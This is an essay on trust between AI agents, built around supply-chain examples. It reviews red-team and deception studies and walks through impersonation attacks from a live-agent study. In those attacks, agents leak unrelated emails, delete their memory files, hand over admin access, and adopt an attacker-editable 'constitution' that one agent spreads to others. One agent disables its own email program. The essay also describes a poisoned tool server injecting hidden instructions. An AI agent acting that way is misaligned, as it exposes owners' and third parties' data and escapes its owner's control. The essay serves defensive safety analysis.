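In an open environment, an organization may not know who runs the other agent, what its goals are, or whether it is an AI. Good behavior is weak evidence that the agent can be trusted, because a track record takes many interactions to build and a hostile agent can fake one. Gradient Institute therefore advises organizations to assume that any counterparty may be adversarial, and describes two ways to operate under that assumption.

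One approach is to narrow the agent's scope, which the government's summary of *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls "Trust nobody". The agent gets few tools, fixed procedures and strict rules. Testers attack it from outside, as a hostile counterparty would, and from inside, by playing the agent's own model and trying to break out of its restrictions. This suits an agent that processes claims or helps customers choose from a catalogue. The manufacturer's payment limit works the same way. Like the permission systems that contain prompt injections, it doesn't depend on recognizing an attack.

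The other approach is to give the agent broad freedom but have it use shared identity registries and reputation systems to find counterparties that follow the same voluntary standards. Gradient Institute calls this polycentric governance, because several independent bodies share it. Most of what this requires doesn't exist yet. The technical standards for identity are mature, but no widely trusted body issues credentials to agents. Reputation systems have to withstand both fake identities and language models' tendency to weight praise over criticism when summarizing reviews, and according to Gradient Institute, no system in use does both. For now, a safety case can rely on the first approach much more easily than the second.

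### A game of Werewolf and a rigged debate

Gradient Institute cites a hidden-role game as evidence that agents struggle to recognize a hostile partner. In *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025), eight language-model agents played Werewolf. Two players are secretly werewolves, who try to kill someone each night, and every day all the players debate and vote on whom to expel. The other six include a Seer, who can check one player's role each night, and a Doctor, who can protect one player. The werewolves win once they make up at least half of the remaining players. They won 70% of games, the other side won 10%, and 20% had no winner.

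Gradient Institute adds that the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. But Agarwal and colleagues had no human players for comparison and don't name the language model. The rules also favor the werewolves when nobody can tell who they are. Suppose there were no Seer or Doctor and the group expelled someone at random every day. After the first night, five villagers and two werewolves would remain, and the villagers' chance of winning would be

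$$\frac{2}{7}\times\frac{7}{15} + \frac{5}{7}\times\frac{2}{15} = \frac{8}{35} \approx 23\%.$$

The first vote has a 2/7 chance of expelling a werewolf, and the villagers' chance of winning is 7/15 if it does and 2/15 if it doesn't. The werewolves would therefore win 77% of games without deceiving anyone. The debates don't seem to have helped the villagers much, which supports the worry about detection, but we can learn little from the 70% about how skillfully the werewolves lied.

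The sample may also be much smaller than the 100 games Agarwal and colleagues report. They give an average of 32.4 statements per game, but their breakdown by role covers only 324 statements, which is what 10 games would produce. Seven wins in ten games would be consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

I find another of their results more useful. On average, about 60% of observers flagged a werewolf's statement as deceptive, and just as many flagged statements by the Seer and the Doctor, the villagers' most valuable allies.

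Gradient Institute's other main evidence concerns persuasion. In *When collaboration fails*, Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026) found that a single adversary arguing confidently for wrong answers can lower a group's accuracy by 10–40%. Gradient Institute gives this as 10 to 40 percentage points, which may not be the same. If a group is right 80% of the time, a relative drop of 40% leaves it at 48%, while a drop of 40 points leaves it at 40%.

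An adversarial agent may do some of the damage without persuading the others. Suppose three agents decide by majority vote, and each is independently right 80% of the time. The majority is then right about 90% of the time. If one of the three always votes for a wrong answer, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 64% of the time.

Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, came closer to isolating persuasion by comparing accuracy in the first and last rounds of a debate, with the adversary present in both. Groups of weaker models lost about 9 to 30 points, depending on the model and the task. Results for groups of GPT-4o, the most resilient model in the study, ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9. These groups also agreed with the adversary less by the end.

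Newer models may therefore be harder to persuade, but their adversaries will have newer models too. Ko, Shin and colleagues found in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* that a deciding agent's accuracy fell when it faced more adversaries, more capable peers or longer arguments.

These experiments are decent evidence that an agent shouldn't rely on spotting a hostile partner, but they don't show how common hostile partners are. For that, Gradient Institute cites a study of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which researchers documented 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours. An agent that reads such a site should expect an attack.

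### Instability without an enemy

The 2026 Singapore Consensus treats adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability as separate principles. This makes sense, because distrusting counterparties doesn't prevent failures that nobody intends. In an example similar to one Gradient Institute uses, thousands of shopping agents all switch to the cheapest insurer. That insurer raises its price in response, the agents all move to the next one, and the cycle repeats. Prices would swing this way even if every agent correctly verified that every insurer was honest.

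Delays between a decision and the resulting purchase would dampen the swings, but one company can't impose them on a whole market. A safety case that covers both problems needs attack tests to check resilience and simulations with many ordinary agents to check stability. Gradient Institute's framework includes both kinds of failure, but the advice to distrust strangers doesn't address instability.

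### Two weeks with live agents

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe how twenty AI researchers interacted with six live agents over two weeks in February 2026. Some interactions were friendly, and in others the researchers tried to break the agents. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. Each had a human owner, a virtual machine with unrestricted command-line access, an email account, and memory files it could edit. People and agents talked on Discord, a messaging service.

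Many of the failures began with an agent trusting a claim it had not properly checked:

- A researcher who was not the owner said that time was running out. The agent sent a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher, and later the text of nine.
- Another agent refused to reveal a Social Security number from an email, but handed over the whole email with the number in it.
- A researcher changed their Discord name to the owner's. The agent noticed, because the account's ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name, and there the agent deleted its own memory files and handed over administrative access.
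- A researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a "constitution" that the researcher could edit. The agent refused new instructions about half the time, but the researcher reworded them until it complied. It removed people from the server and, unprompted, passed the document on to other agents.

Some agents overreacted instead. One agreed to keep a stranger's secret and disabled its own email program to protect it, but the email was still on the provider's server.

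The agents also did some things well. One taught another to download research papers, and together they worked out why the first set of instructions failed on the second machine. One agent refused to spread a malicious message to other agents. It also refused more than 14 variations of an attempt to use fake authority tags and role-play to get restricted technical information from it.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen, not to measure how often they do, and they did not record every failed attack. They also departed from the security advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agents. OpenClaw is not meant to be used by several people who don't trust each other. Their setup was nearly the opposite of the locked-down agent that Gradient Institute describes, so the study shows what can go wrong without that guidance but doesn't test how well the guidance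 works.

### What distrust gives up

The agent can assume that a stranger may be hostile without refusing to deal with it, or starting a fight as the agents on Anthropic's shared server did. Suppose the manufacturer could place 200 orders a year, worth £2,400 each, with suppliers it doesn't know. An honest supplier saves it £300 per order. Hostile suppliers, who receive 5% of the orders, deliver nothing. If the manufacturer pays only after inspecting the goods, each order costs £20 to inspect, and a hostile supplier costs it £120 in staff time instead of £2,400.

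| Policy | Yearly gain | Worthwhile until hostile suppliers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all strangers | £0 | – |
| Pay in advance | £33,000 | 11% of orders |
| Pay after inspection | £51,800 | 67% of orders |

With inspection, the manufacturer can treat every stranger as a possible fraudster and still keep most of the benefit of trading with them.

Relying only on limits rules out cooperation that no limit can protect. A supplier might deliver faster if it could see the production schedule, but the manufacturer can't take the schedule back if the supplier sells it to a competitor, so it needs a reason to trust that particular supplier before sharing it.

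### What an identity check can support

An identity check shows who runs an agent, not what the agent will do. It can still support a weaker assumption if the owner has something to lose. Let $G$ be what a supplier would gain by cheating, $V$ the value of the future business it would lose if customers found out, and $q$ the chance that they would. A supplier who cares only about money has no reason to cheat if

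$$qV > G.$$

With $G$ = £20,000, $V$ = £50,000 and $q$ = 80%, cheating costs the supplier an expected £40,000, so the reactive assumption is reasonable. If the supplier can return under a new name, $V$ is close to zero and the argument fails. The inequality also doesn't cover a saboteur who doesn't care about money, or an agent that misleads its customers without its owner's knowledge.

Fake identities can inflate a reputation too. Gradient Institute reports that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook to about 17,000 people, an average of roughly 88 each. A reputation system that counted one person's 88 agents as independent reviewers would be easy to fool, though running that many agents isn't dishonest. Each agent's identity therefore has to lead back to a person or company, so that the system can count reviews from the same source only once.

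It also matters whose identity the system checks. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets a merchant recognize that an AI agent is making a purchase for a cardholder, but the buyer's agent can't tell from this whether the merchant is honest.

### When a trusted partner is compromised

An identity check doesn't help if an attacker has taken over a genuine account. Suppose the manufacturer has 20 honest suppliers, each with an independent 2% chance per year of having its agent compromised. The chance of at least one compromise in a year is $1 - 0.98^{20}$, or about 33%. The manufacturer should expect a compromised supplier agent every few years, even if it chose its suppliers well.

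The agents in the two-week study reached the right answer in a test of this kind, but they checked it badly. A researcher emailed two of them, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, then confirmed their judgment by messaging the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would have controlled if the story had been true. They also reassured each other, although both relied on that same account. The manufacturer should instead confirm a suspicious request through a separate channel, such as a phone number it recorded when it signed the contract.

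An attack can also come through a tool that many companies share. Gradient Institute describes an attacker adding hidden instructions to the responses of a popular server that supplies agents with market data. Within hours, agents at dozens of organizations are running those instructions. Digital signatures can prove who published a tool, but they don't help if the attacker has the publisher's signing key.

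The manufacturer can still trust some suppliers more than others, as long as it limits what a compromise could cost. If it divides its £1.2 million evenly among 20 suppliers, it spends £5,000 a month with each. If it pays trusted suppliers in advance and takes a month to notice a compromise, a monthly cap keeps the loss to about £5,000. Without the cap, the attacker could ask for a year's payments at once and take £60,000, the full loss the safety case allows.
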